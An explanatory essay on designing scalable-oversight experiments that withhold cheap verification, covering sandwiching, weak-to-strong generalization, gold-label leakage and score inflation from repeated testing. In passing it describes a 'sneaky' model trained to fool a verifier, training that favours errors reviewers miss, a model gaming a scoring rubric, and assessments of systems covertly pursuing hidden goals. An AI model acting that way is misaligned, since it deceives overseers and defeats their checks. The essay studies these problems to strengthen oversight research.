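# Designing oversight testbeds that deliberately remove cheap verification

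## What is cheap verification, and why take it away in an experiment?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable AI system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits this framing to a 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues. Researchers design supervision procedures called oversight protocols. In debate, for example, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, the person or weaker model that has to decide whether an output is good. In assisted review, a model points out possible flaws in another model's work before the judge decides.

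Researchers usually test a protocol on tasks with cheap verification, meaning a quick and reliable way to tell whether an output is right, such as an answer key or a test suite. But they hope to use the protocol on work that has no such check. Some experiments therefore deliberately withhold the check during judging and grade the results only afterward.

A person with no medical training who describes symptoms to a language model may get fluent, specific advice but have no easy way to tell whether it is good. Cotra (2021) used a similar example in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. OpenAI's GPT-3 had absorbed so much text about illnesses and remedies that it could plausibly have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued a prompt as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who in some sense understand less about illness than the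 model could get the best advice it was capable of giving, and how they could tell that they had got it.

GPT-3 is obsolete, but someone reading a model's medical advice is no better able to check it than they were in 2021. They can judge its tone and whether it agrees with what they have heard before. They can also follow it and see whether they recover, but recovery proves little because most minor illnesses pass anyway. A doctor might spot a serious mistake in a minute. So whether verification is cheap depends on who does it, and experimenters can use this difference.

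### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Cotra called tasks like health advice fuzzy, meaning that no simple algorithm or hard-coded rule supplies an adequate training signal for them. She contrasted them with the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. It can still reach its full playing strength with enough training on wins and losses, because the rules of Go determine who has won. A task is not necessarily hard to oversee just because a system is far better at it than any human.

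*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. One of the paper's examples is proving a mathematical result. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about an output. Health advice includes both kinds. The maximum daily dose of a common painkiller is a crisp question, while whether someone with chronic back pain should have surgery is often a fuzzy one.

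A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Almost anybody can say whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard to supervise" only for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Adding more judges can correct for noise but not for systematic error. Suppose 25 judges err independently and each reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. Their majority vote is right about 98% of the time. But if some feature of the output, such as a confident tone, misleads people so that each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further.

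Training makes this worse. A developer who trains a model on human approval selects for outputs that people approve of, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They class writing as a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise, so they don't treat current models' good prose as much evidence about harder kinds of judgement. A testbed has the same limitation if its task is merely vague and people's impressions are roughly right, because it leaves out the errors that reviewers are likely to miss.

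### Producing an answer and checking one

Much of the hope behind scalable oversight rests on the assumption that evaluating work is easier than generating it. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on his experiments at OpenAI, Leike (2024) called this a common theme of the field. If this holds, a judge can supervise somebody more able than themselves, as a reader can rank novels they could never have written. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap.

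The gap has a firm basis in some domains. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish this computational gap from a factual one and an aesthetic one. To study the factual gap, they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognise a correct statement of a fact before they could produce it. The aesthetic gap, such as that between judging a novel and writing one, is the closest of the three to fuzzy work, and Davidson and colleagues note that its outputs are hard to measure objectively.

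In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the generation-verification gap in short fiction. A model has this gap if, for some N, the story it picks as the best of its N attempts is better on average than a single attempt. The researchers had each of two small Qwen3 models compare its own stories in pairs and pick the one with the most wins. The picked stories were better on average than single attempts from N = 2 onwards, and the margin grew with N and was larger for the bigger model.

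This is evidence against the view that the gap vanishes on fuzzy tasks, but the quality scores came from another model, GPT-5.2. Strictly, then, the experiment shows that a small model's judgements of fiction agree with a large model's. Human raters also preferred stories from a model trained on such self-judgements in 70.5% of comparisons. What people prefer may be close to what is good in short fiction, but it need not be in a treatment plan.

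On other tasks, the gap between the difficulty of producing an answer and that of checking it shrinks or reverses. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, while finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Checking can also be harder when many answers are acceptable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that a generator needs to find only one correct answer, whereas a verifier must judge whatever answer it is given, including borderline cases. For example, it is easy to write down two graphs with different structures (give one of them an extra edge), but there is no known fast method for deciding whether any two given graphs differ in structure.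 (The paper calls this second problem NP-hard, which has not been proved, but the example doesn't depend on it.) Fuzzy tasks tend to have many acceptable answers, so they are prone to this reversal.

Verification can be hard even on tasks with clear right answers. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper on the ICLR 2026 conference site, reports that language models are often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same problems, in areas including program synthesis and multi-step problem solving. This seems to conflict with the result on invented facts, but both can be true, because recognising a single fact requires no reasoning, while finding the faulty step in someone else's argument requires a lot. Researchers have to measure the size of the gap on each task, and to do that they need to know which answers were right.

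### The three jobs of a gold label

An experiment's gold label is the answer or grade that researchers treat as correct. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) gives two reasons why the ability to evaluate work matters so much for automating it. Developers can train on the evaluation directly, and even if they don't, they can use it to try things and keep what improves performance. In an oversight experiment, evaluation has three separate uses.

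Researchers can use gold labels to correct a judge during training. Leike described a set-up with three models working on grade-school maths. An "honest" model had to solve each problem correctly and convince a small verifier, a "sneaky" model had to convince it of a wrong solution, and the verifier had to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Because the problems had known answers, training could penalise the verifier every time it was fooled. People also became more accurate at judging the honest model's solutions as the rounds went on. When the team trained a model for correctness alone, human accuracy fell.

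Experimenters also need true labels to decide which method to keep. Leike's team had a small model label data for a larger one, trained the larger one on those imperfect labels, and compared it with a copy trained on the true labels. The larger model did clearly better than the small one across a range of standard language tasks, but only barely better on reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two responses is better. Leike remarked that someone who had seen only the language-task results would have expected far better results on reward modelling. Without true labels for reward modelling, the team would probably have kept the method and been wrong about how well it worked there.

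A gold label also shows when to stop. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model against a fixed scoring rubric, its training reward rose steadily almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the untrained model didn't consistently improve. The model was learning to score well on the rubric, and anyone looking only at the reward curve would have had reason to keep training until the end. The researchers could see the problem because they had a second score from outside the training loop, though that score also came from a model. Judges need a stopping signal as much as experimenters do, because a judge who keeps questioning a persuasive model may be getting closer to the truth or only becoming more convinced.

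### Work that comes without labels

How much of this help is available varies by field. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. "Number-go-up" research has a clear metric, such as how well a model predicts text, and the metric can do all three jobs. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, people have to make vaguer judgments about whether an experiment was well conducted or what it means, but new data and formal proofs regularly correct those judgments, and the track record is good. "Conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, has neither a clear metric nor this regular correction. People reach a view by thinking and arguing, and no later result shows whether they were right.

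The division is about how work can be evaluated, not what kind of cleverness it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics, so Carlsmith counts it as normal science. A forecast about the next century has a right answer, but nobody can look it up when they need to act on the forecast.

Take a safety assessment, in which reviewers estimate whether a new AI system is covertly pursuing a hidden goal. A reviewer who approves a flawed assessment hears nothing back, so their judgement does not improve. A team comparing two review procedures can see which one reviewers found more convincing, but not which one caught more errors, and they will stop checking at whatever point they feel satisfied. In most sciences time makes up for this in the end. Physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed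 medium for light waves, until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety cannot count on the same slow correction, because the event that exposes an over-optimistic assessment may be the release of a dangerous system. (They also worry about how to add up many pieces of evidence that share the same hidden flaw.)

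Researchers disagree about how much alignment work lacks cheap verification. Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research is ordinary empirical science, which people can evaluate reasonably well. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that such work is often less well defined than it looks. In an automated search for a model's bad behaviour, for example, somebody has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, and how to read an ambiguous transcript. If they are right, oversight without cheap verification is a common problem in the field, not one limited to its more philosophical work.

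### Keeping the score but hiding it

Leike described the supervision problem as sorting outputs into good and bad without access to the labels, and said this "seems, a priori, impossible" because it's unclear how anyone would know they were making progress. An experiment that never obtains a final score has nothing to compare its verdicts with. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) makes the same point about automated checkers. On a truly fuzzy task, nobody can observe the errors a checker lets through, because seeing them requires a source of truth independent of the checker.

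But an experiment in which labels are always available tests an easier problem. The judge learns from corrections that they will not get in real use. The experimenter can try forty versions of a protocol and keep the one that scores best, which fits the method to the labels. Experiments also tend to use tasks that are easy to check. *benchmarking real work* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that fuzzy tasks rarely enter benchmarks because they are hard to grade. It suggests that benchmarks therefore overstate models' abilities, since models do best where they can check their own progress. Its evidence for this overstatement is mostly anecdotal, but it hardly needs evidence to show that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade.

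One response is to handicap the judge. In another of Leike's experiments, people looked for faulty code without being allowed to run it or write tests, and some had help from a model trained to criticise. In the maths study, the problems were so easy that the team gave its human judges only 45 seconds each. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* uses maths problems with a reliable answer key but withholds the key from the checker, a setup it compares to a wind tunnel. Such experiments produce results that are easy to measure, though those for the code critic were inconclusive. But the tasks still have clear right answers, and a slip in arithmetic may be nothing like a bad judgement about what an experiment means. The wind-tunnel paper acknowledges that nobody has yet run its method on a truly fuzzy task.

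Leike also suggested planting a flaw in a response, so that the experimenter knows which of two versions is worse without knowing how good the original was. This gives a usable label for almost any kind of work, but he noted that it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones.

The more ambitious designs all have a final scorer, meaning an expert, a real-world outcome or an answer key used to grade the result after the experiment ends. Researchers have four main techniques. They can hide the gold labels from the judges and from the experimenters who tune the protocol, so that nobody can improve a method by watching its score. They can give expert questions to judges from outside the field, as in sandwiching, where non-experts supervise a model and experts stay out until grading. They can set long, open-ended tasks that have no answer key and are hard to judge at a glance. They can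 also blind the final scoring, so that graders don't know which method produced each output.

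## What did the first sandwiching experiment withhold, and what did it reveal?

Cotra proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, the post that contains the health-advice example. In 2020, OpenAI had used human feedback to train a model that summarised Reddit posts better than the posters themselves had, but the workers who rated the summaries could still tell good ones from bad ones. Cotra wanted to go a step further, with experiments in which the people giving feedback couldn't reliably judge the model's output but somebody else could.

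### Cotra's proposal

Experimenters choose a fuzzy task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, so that its ability is sandwiched between theirs. They first train the model on demonstrations and feedback from the more able group, which shows how well it can perform. Then they try to match that performance using a process the less able group can carry out.

One of Cotra's examples is translation between English and French. People fluent in both languages train a reference model. Then people who know only one of the languages, with at most a dictionary for the other, try to train a model that translates equally well. In another example, software engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who can't program try to train one that does it equally well.

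An English speaker with no French can't train a translator just by marking the good translations, because they don't know which ones are good. Cotra expected such people to need several kinds of help. Other models could explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, and the model under supervision could justify its output in simpler language. Experimenters could also split a problem among many workers, or find ways to separate the workers' good judgements from their mistakes.

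The reference model makes the result measurable. If the monolinguals' translator is as good as the bilinguals', the oversight method has made up for what the monolinguals don't know. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design and measures an oversight method by the gap between the alignment non-experts achieve and the alignment experts achieve.

A team could get good medical advice from a model by fine-tuning it on a large collection of advice written by doctors, but this shortcut would ruin the experiment. One reader of Cotra's post worried that it would make the problem too easy. The team would learn nothing about supervising a model that knows more than any doctor, since no such collection would exist for that model.

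Another commenter thought it 80% likely that nobody could solve the problem across domains without major conceptual progress. This commenter expected many readers to miss the requirement that makes the problem interesting, which is that the experts and any data from them must be wholly absent from the training process. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasised this more. An appendix to her post already included a version of the rule, under which the tools assisting the less able group must not draw on the more able group's expertise.

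The rule can apply only to the model that the non-experts supervise, because experts do train the reference model. Much of the supervised model's useful knowledge still comes from the large amount of expert writing it was trained to predict during pretraining. The rule allows this, but it forbids using experts to find out which parts of that knowledge to trust.

Sandwiching also assumes that the experts are right wherever the two groups disagree. One reader pointed out that this assumption fails for moral questions. If the non-experts mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly don't, a method that turns the non-experts' feedback into the experts' opinions hasn't corrected any mistake. The design suits tasks where both groups want the same thing and the experts know more about how to get it.

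### The inner and outer loops

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the proposal as a research programme with two loops and reports a first experiment, run mostly at the AI company Anthropic. In the inner loop, non-experts try one approach after another to get the model to do the task reliably. They may not ask the experts for help or read anything the experts have written. The loop ends when the non-experts are convinced they have succeeded. The experts examine the model only after the loop ends, and compare it with one they have supervised themselves.

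In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to revise the oversight strategy, then run the inner loop again. Eventually they should be able to tell whether any strategy of that type works on the task and, if none does, how often they fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be. The researchers want a strategy that lets non-experts succeed in the inner loop on the first attempt, without feedback from the outer loop, because in real use there may be no expert who can give it.

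So the design tests the decision to stop as well as the quality of the model. The stopping problem is to decide, without seeing any correct answers, when a method is good enough to rely on. Suppose two groups of non-experts each produce a model that gives good medical advice 75% of the time. One group concludes that its model isn't ready, and the other releases it to patients. Experts would grade both models the same, but only the second group has made a dangerous mistake.

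### What the participants did

Bowman and colleagues used two existing sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for exams, from high school to professional level. QuALITY's questions are about stories and articles of around 5,000 words. These usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the researchers gave participants only five minutes per question. Participants therefore lacked subject knowledge for MMLU and reading time for QuALITY.

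Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. Each answered 100 questions with help from an AI assistant, then a different 100 without it, and gave their confidence in every answer. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, fine-tuned for helpful conversation and far weaker than current models. Participants could question it however they liked, and could press a reset button to remove its access to the earlier conversation.

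One MMLU question asked for the legal name of a provision in a deed that limited how buyers could subdivide some farmland. A participant described the case to the assistant, then reset the assistant and asked what each possible term meant. After a second reset, the participant asked the full question. The assistant correctly called the provision a negative covenant.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
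|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On average, a person with the assistant beat the best result for the model alone by about ten percentage points on both tasks. The researchers got that result by sampling 20 chains of reasoning per question and keeping the one that a separate preference model scored highest. On MMLU they also showed the model five questions with their correct answers, which they acknowledge gave it some expert help.

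The averages leave out one participant from each task. Working alone, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, well above the model, so they weren't non-experts in the sense sandwiching requires. Including them would have raised the unassisted averages to about 63% and 57%. The researchers had good reason to exclude them, but concede that this makes it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help.

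Even without the outlier, the model had little advantage over the participants on MMLU. Asked directly, it did exactly as well as the average participant, and its best result only matched the vote of four unassisted people. The gain on MMLU seems to come from combining two parties of similar ability who knew different things. On QuALITY, the model clearly outperformed people who had five minutes, though they could have answered most of the questions themselves with half an hour to read.

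Based on published estimates of expert performance, the assistant closed a little over half of the gap between unassisted participants and experts on MMLU, and a little over 60% of it on QuALITY. These comparisons are rough, and the MMLU expert estimate is itself a guess at how a committee of specialists would do. The gain may also be particular to these tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how judges' prior beliefs affect oversight, notes that other studies of people working with AI found the benefits highly task-dependent.

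### A fixed model and an answer key

Bowman and colleagues relaxed Cotra's proposal in two ways, both of which they hoped to undo in later work. First, they let participants talk to the assistant but not retrain it, whereas Cotra wanted projects to fine-tune an existing model. They argue that a success under this restriction is nearly as informative as one in the full design, because reliable answers are valuable in themselves and could later serve as training data.

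This seems too generous. As Bowkis and colleagues warned, training on human approval favours errors that reviewers miss. A fixed assistant can't adapt to its judges in this way, so the experiment can't show whether their judgement would remain reliable once a model had trained on it.

The other relaxation was to grade answers with an answer key instead of involving experts. This made the experiment cheap and its scores unambiguous, but it limited the researchers to tasks with clear correct answers, whereas Cotra had proposed sandwiching for fuzzy ones. Because no expert supervised a reference model, the researchers also couldn't measure how much better the assistant might have done under good supervision.

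Multiple-choice questions also give judges help they wouldn't have with open-ended work. Participants found it useful to ask the assistant about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting it in between. Since exactly one option was correct, they could tell something was wrong if the answers contradicted each other. A patient asking how to treat back pain can't make this check, because they don't have a list of four treatments of which exactly one is guaranteed to be right.

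On QuALITY, participants also checked the assistant's answers by asking for a supporting quotation and searching the text for it, or by looking up an unusual word the assistant had mentioned. This couldn't settle every question, but it was quick and didn't depend on trusting the assistant. The time limit prevented participants from verifying answers by reading the whole text, but it still allowed this partial check.

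Participants reported that the assistant was more helpful on questions of fact than on questions of interpretation. When asked about the message of a story, it tended to invent things or rely on weak hints in the text. These are only impressions, but they suggest that the main results would have been worse on tasks that need more judgement. The researchers add that multiple-choice questions are fairly common on the web, so the model had already trained on the task to some extent.

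Later researchers have tried to keep more of the original design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, a user without the expertise to specify or check a piece of software works with a model on a requirements document. The document has no answer key, so an expert who did not help produce it then evaluates it.

### Showing the answer after every question

In a third departure from the proposal, the researchers showed participants the correct answer right after they submitted their own, which removed the stopping problem. A participant who got 23 of the first 30 questions right can roughly judge how reliable their method is, and can drop a way of questioning that keeps failing. Someone who uses a model for medical advice has no such record. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that overseers who are genuinely uncertain don't get to see the correct answer, and that showing it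 removes one of the main difficulties sandwiching is meant to create.

Participants didn't have to decide when to stop or say whether the method was fit for use. Everyone answered 100 questions with the assistant, whereas in the full design, non-experts end the inner loop when they are convinced that their method works.

The researchers showed participants the answers to encourage exploration, since people try a wider range of approaches when they can see which ones work. They also expected participants to learn little they could reuse, because the questions covered such varied subjects. As a further safeguard, participants completed the assisted questions first, so anything they learned would have raised their later, unassisted scores and made the assistant look less useful.

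To check for learning, the researchers compared the first and second halves of each participant's assisted work. Five of the eight participants improved, but the average gain was only 0.7%.

This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the assistant raised people's accuracy above their own unassisted level, but it is weak evidence that the reveal made no difference to how they used the assistant. Each half contained only 50 questions per person. Even if every answer were independent, the average change would have a standard error of about three percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a real gain of four or five points. Participants may also have learned most of what they needed in the first ten questions, which would have raised their scores in both halves.

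Their notes suggest that they learned to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They could have noticed some of this without help, for instance by redoing a sum, but it is much easier to learn when somebody marks every answer.

Leakage is information from the gold labels that reaches the people or models in an experiment while it is still running. Here it came from the instructions as well as the answers shown on screen. The QuALITY instructions told participants that the assistant would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right if they simply let it answer, which someone must have learned by grading its answers. The instructions also warned that the assistant was reluctant to contradict itself, and shared questioning techniques that had helped earlier participants. A non-expert facing a new model on a new task would have to discover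 all of this alone.

For follow-up work, Bowman and colleagues proposed letting participants practise on a task other than the main one. Participants would gain experience with the assistant without learning how well their method works on the main task. They would then have to judge whether that experience carried over, as a real overseer would.

### Confident and wrong

Participants had to decide when they had asked enough about each question, though nobody had to declare a method finished. On MMLU they averaged about 11 turns and two resets before they answered. With access to the assistant, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% and their accuracy from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

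The problem is larger in the pooled answers. The researchers combined the four participants' answers to each question in a vote weighted by confidence. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%. About one of those 84 answers should have been wrong, but about 16 were, for an accuracy of 81%. The vote made 22 errors in total, so a supervisor who accepted only the most confident answers would still have let through almost three quarters of the errors.

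Part of this comes from the voting rule, which multiplies the participants' probabilities. If four people are each 80% sure of the same answer, the rule makes the group more than 99.9% sure (the researchers cap this at 99%). That would be justified if their errors were independent, but all four had consulted the same assistant and could easily have picked up the same falsehood from it. Someone who pooled several people's judgements in a standard way and took the result at face value would therefore be 99% sure, even if no individual felt certain.

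The pattern on QuALITY was milder. The combined answers with maximum confidence were right 88% of the time, on 89 questions. The researchers also measured calibration error, the average gap between people's stated confidence and their actual accuracy. For individual participants, using the assistant doubled this error on MMLU, from 6 to 12 percentage points, but cut it from 17 to 7 on QuALITY, possibly because QuALITY participants could check the assistant against the text, while MMLU participants had little to go on besides its responses. The two tasks differ in too many ways to establish this, but the results are consistent with judges becoming overconfident when they lose an independent check.

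One conversation in the paper shows how this can happen. The question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant used the recommended technique, resetting the assistant and asking about the options separately. The assistant denied that laissez-faire leadership had produced the most and, after another reset, denied the same of authoritarian leadership. Both times it favoured a democratic or participative style. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

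The two replies did contradict each other on a smaller point. In one, laissez-faire leadership had produced the least work, and in the other, authoritarian leadership was the least effective. A suspicious reader might have noticed this, but couldn't have learned from it which answer was right. Asking the same question several times exposes a model's random mistakes much better than its consistent ones.

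Participants made these errors while seeing the correct answer after every question, which should have taught them to be more careful. People who never saw an answer would probably have been at least as overconfident. Bowman and colleagues don't claim that their oversight method is adequate, and they say the results are too weak to justify using it where the stakes are high. They did show that researchers could run a useful experiment of this kind with the models of 2022, although their version left out the stopping problem.

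### Models in place of the non-experts

A single round of an experiment with people can take several weeks, because researchers have to design and pilot a procedure, recruit participants and give them at least tens of minutes per question. If a weaker language model plays the non-expert, the same round may take only hours. For example, a small model can judge a debate between two larger ones about an exam question, or a model that can take in only a short text can question another model that has read the whole document.

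With this substitution, if the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one should simply ask the stronger one for the answer and repeat it, which involves no oversight. The experimenter therefore has to give the weaker model a reason to distrust the stronger one. Debate does this by telling one side to argue for a wrong answer. In a proposed chess experiment, a weak player would consult a strong program that sometimes recommends bad moves, and the experimenter would control how often it does so and how well it disguises them. But deliberate sabotage may look quite different from the flaws a model picks up in ordinary training.

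A small model is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. It may miss errors that any adult would notice, or be unaffected by flattery that would persuade a person. One critic of the idea argued that sandwiching is interesting because people have to convey what they want to a model more competent than they are. An experiment in which a small model picks one of four answers leaves this out, because the small model has no wishes to convey.

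For these reasons, such experiments are better suited to screening protocols than to replacing human trials. But their speed also makes it easier to fit a protocol to the gold labels. A team that could test a handful of protocols a year with human participants can test dozens in a week with models, and even if the judge never sees the gold labels, the experimenters see how each run scored against them.

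## How can gold labels be kept from the experimenters?

Experimenters who can score their own attempts use the scores to guide many of their decisions. A team supervising a model on work nobody can check would have to make the same decisions without scores.

Suppose a team tests debate on medical questions that have an answer key, and shows the judges only the transcripts. The team tries debates of two, four and six rounds and keeps the length at which the judges are most accurate. While it trains the debaters, it saves a copy every few hours and later uses whichever copy gave the best accuracy, so it is in effect using the key to decide when to stop training. It compares debate with several other protocols and writes up the winner. Before publishing, it drops six questions as badly worded, along with one judge who doesn't seem to have been trying.

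Dropping bad questions often improves an experiment, but here the team probably noticed the bad ones because debate failed on them, and few people reread a question that their favoured protocol got right. Even a sound exclusion may depend on the answer key. Bowman and colleagues excluded two participants from their averages for doing too well on their own, which they could know only from graded answers.

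When experimenters can see the gold labels, the reported accuracy is inflated, because the team chose its protocol partly because it happened to do well on those questions. Testing on a large set of fresh questions would correct for that. But the result would still depend on the team having had labels to learn, for example, that six-round debate suits medical questions. Without labels, the team might have chosen two rounds or a different protocol, and done worse than the published result.

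### True labels in the weak-to-strong experiments

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes its use of true labels in enough detail for a reader to check each of these routes. Leike's comparison of language tasks with reward modelling is based on this OpenAI work. A larger "strong" model, the student, trains on the imperfect labels of a small "weak" model, which has learned the task from true labels. The accuracy of a copy of the strong model trained on true labels serves as the ceiling.

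The measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

The PGR is 0.5 if the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 70% and the ceiling is 80%. It is 0 if the student copies its supervisor's every mistake, and 1 if the student does as well as it would have with true labels. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, plain training gave a median PGR of about 0.25. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the weak labels, raised this to nearly 0.8. On reward modelling, plain training usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

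Burns and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they scored their methods against the true labels "many times while iterating", but held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the 22 language datasets. They tuned their settings on smaller models and eight of the datasets. The results on GPT-4 therefore couldn't have guided the tuning, but the safeguard is only partial, because the smaller models belong to the same family as GPT-4 and the datasets resemble one another.

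Burns and colleagues were stricter about when to stop training. On language tasks, they stopped when the student best matched a separate set of weak labels, and on chess puzzles and reward modelling they trained for a fixed number of passes through the data. They found that stopping when the student best matched the true labels would have raised PGR on language tasks by 10 percentage points over stopping on weak labels, and by 15 over training to the end. On reward modelling the gain was typically around 5 points. They call this "cheating" and don't count it as a valid method. But OpenAI's *weak to strong generalization*, a shorter account of the work, lists "optimal early stopping" among the approaches that show "signs of life". A reader could easily think that a team without true labels could use it.

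The paper's summary chart shows the best method for each kind of task, and that choice depended on true labels. The chart uses the confidence method for language tasks, bootstrapping (in which each model supervises a slightly larger one) for chess, and extra training on the text of the responses, without the ratings, for reward modelling. The choice matters, since bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Luck probably matters little, since 5,000 chess puzzles give a standard error below one point. But a team without labels wouldn't have known which method to use for each task, so the chart shows better results than such a team could expect. The researchers say that none of their methods works in every setting and present them as proofs of concept.

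Information about the true labels also leaked less obviously, through the balance between the two answers. For each language dataset in which one answer was clearly more common, the researchers randomly dropped examples until the two were equally common, which required the true labels. The confidence method then used this balance by treating exactly half of each batch as positive. This usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few settings. According to the paper, the proportion should come from the weak model's predictions when the data is unbalanced.

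EleutherAI, an open-source research group, repeated the experiment with public models. It used weak labels to decide when to stop training and kept a separate test set with true labels. The strong model beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left any room for improvement, but most attempts to improve on plain training failed. The confidence method did better than plain training on 16 of the 21, but its average gain was too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with the original results, which suggest little benefit for models of this size, but it shows that a method can't be relied on in a new setting without checking. EleutherAI concludes that somebody has to verify that a model has generalised in the desired direction, using something more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

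### The best of a hundred scores

Suppose a team tries 100 oversight methods that each lead to the right verdict 60% of the time. The team scores each method on 200 questions, and the methods' errors are independent. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. So the top-scoring method will appear to be about 69% accurate, nearly nine points above its true accuracy. If it were the only method the team had tried, a result this far above 60% would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.006, and the team could publish it in good faith as a clear improvement.

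The excess grows slowly with the number of methods and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions:

| Equally good methods tried | Excess with 200 questions | Excess with 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 8.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |

Ten attempts do more than half as much damage as a hundred, so a team can't avoid the problem just by keeping the number of attempts moderate. Using more questions helps a lot, but questions that need an expert to grade them are expensive, and experiments with human judges tend to have a few hundred at most.

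Real methods are rarely independent. Two versions of a debate prompt, for example, will fail on many of the same questions. If the correlation between any two methods' scores is 0.75, the excess with 200 questions falls by half, to a little over four points. Methods also differ in quality, so picking the highest score is usually sensible. If true accuracy varied between methods with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the same as the measurement error, the winner would score about 12 points above average. About half of that lead would reflect higher true accuracy, so the team would have found a better method than most but overstated its accuracy by about six points.

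A search that builds on earlier scores can inflate scores further. If 100 methods guess at random on 200 yes-or-no questions, the best will score about 59%. If the team keeps every method that scored above 50% and lets them vote, the vote will score about 66% on those questions and 50% on any others. This wouldn't look improper, because combining promising methods is ordinary practice, but these methods seemed promising only because their guesses happened to match the 200 labels.

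### Limiting what a score gives away

The simplest remedy is to score the winner again on questions that weren't used to choose it. In the first example, its score on 200 new questions would fall back to around 60%, give or take 3.5 points. This works only once, because if the team dislikes the new score and returns to its search, the new questions become part of the search too.

A team can also limit how many scores it sees. A score out of 200 can take 201 values, so it carries at most 7.7 bits of information, while 200 yes-or-no labels hold up to 200 bits. Ten scores can therefore reveal less than half of the information in the labels, but a hundred could reveal all of it. Researchers who use scores in the usual way learn far less than this limit, but hiding the labels still protects them little if the number of scores is unlimited.

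Testbed designers could also make each score less informative. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions an algorithm by Blum and Hardt for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit repeatedly to the same leaderboard. Roughly, entrants see a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, so they can't learn from small random changes.

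Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced a more elaborate method, the reusable holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents it as an algorithm called Thresholdout. The experimenter may study a training set freely, but only the algorithm has access to a second set, the holdout. When the experimenter asks how accurate a method is, the algorithm computes the answer on both sets and compares the two figures, adding random noise to the comparison. If they roughly agree, it returns the training figure, so the experimenter learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, the method has probably overfitted the training set, so the algorithm returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. Mainly methods that generalise poorly use up the budget,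 so experimenters can ask about many that generalise well.

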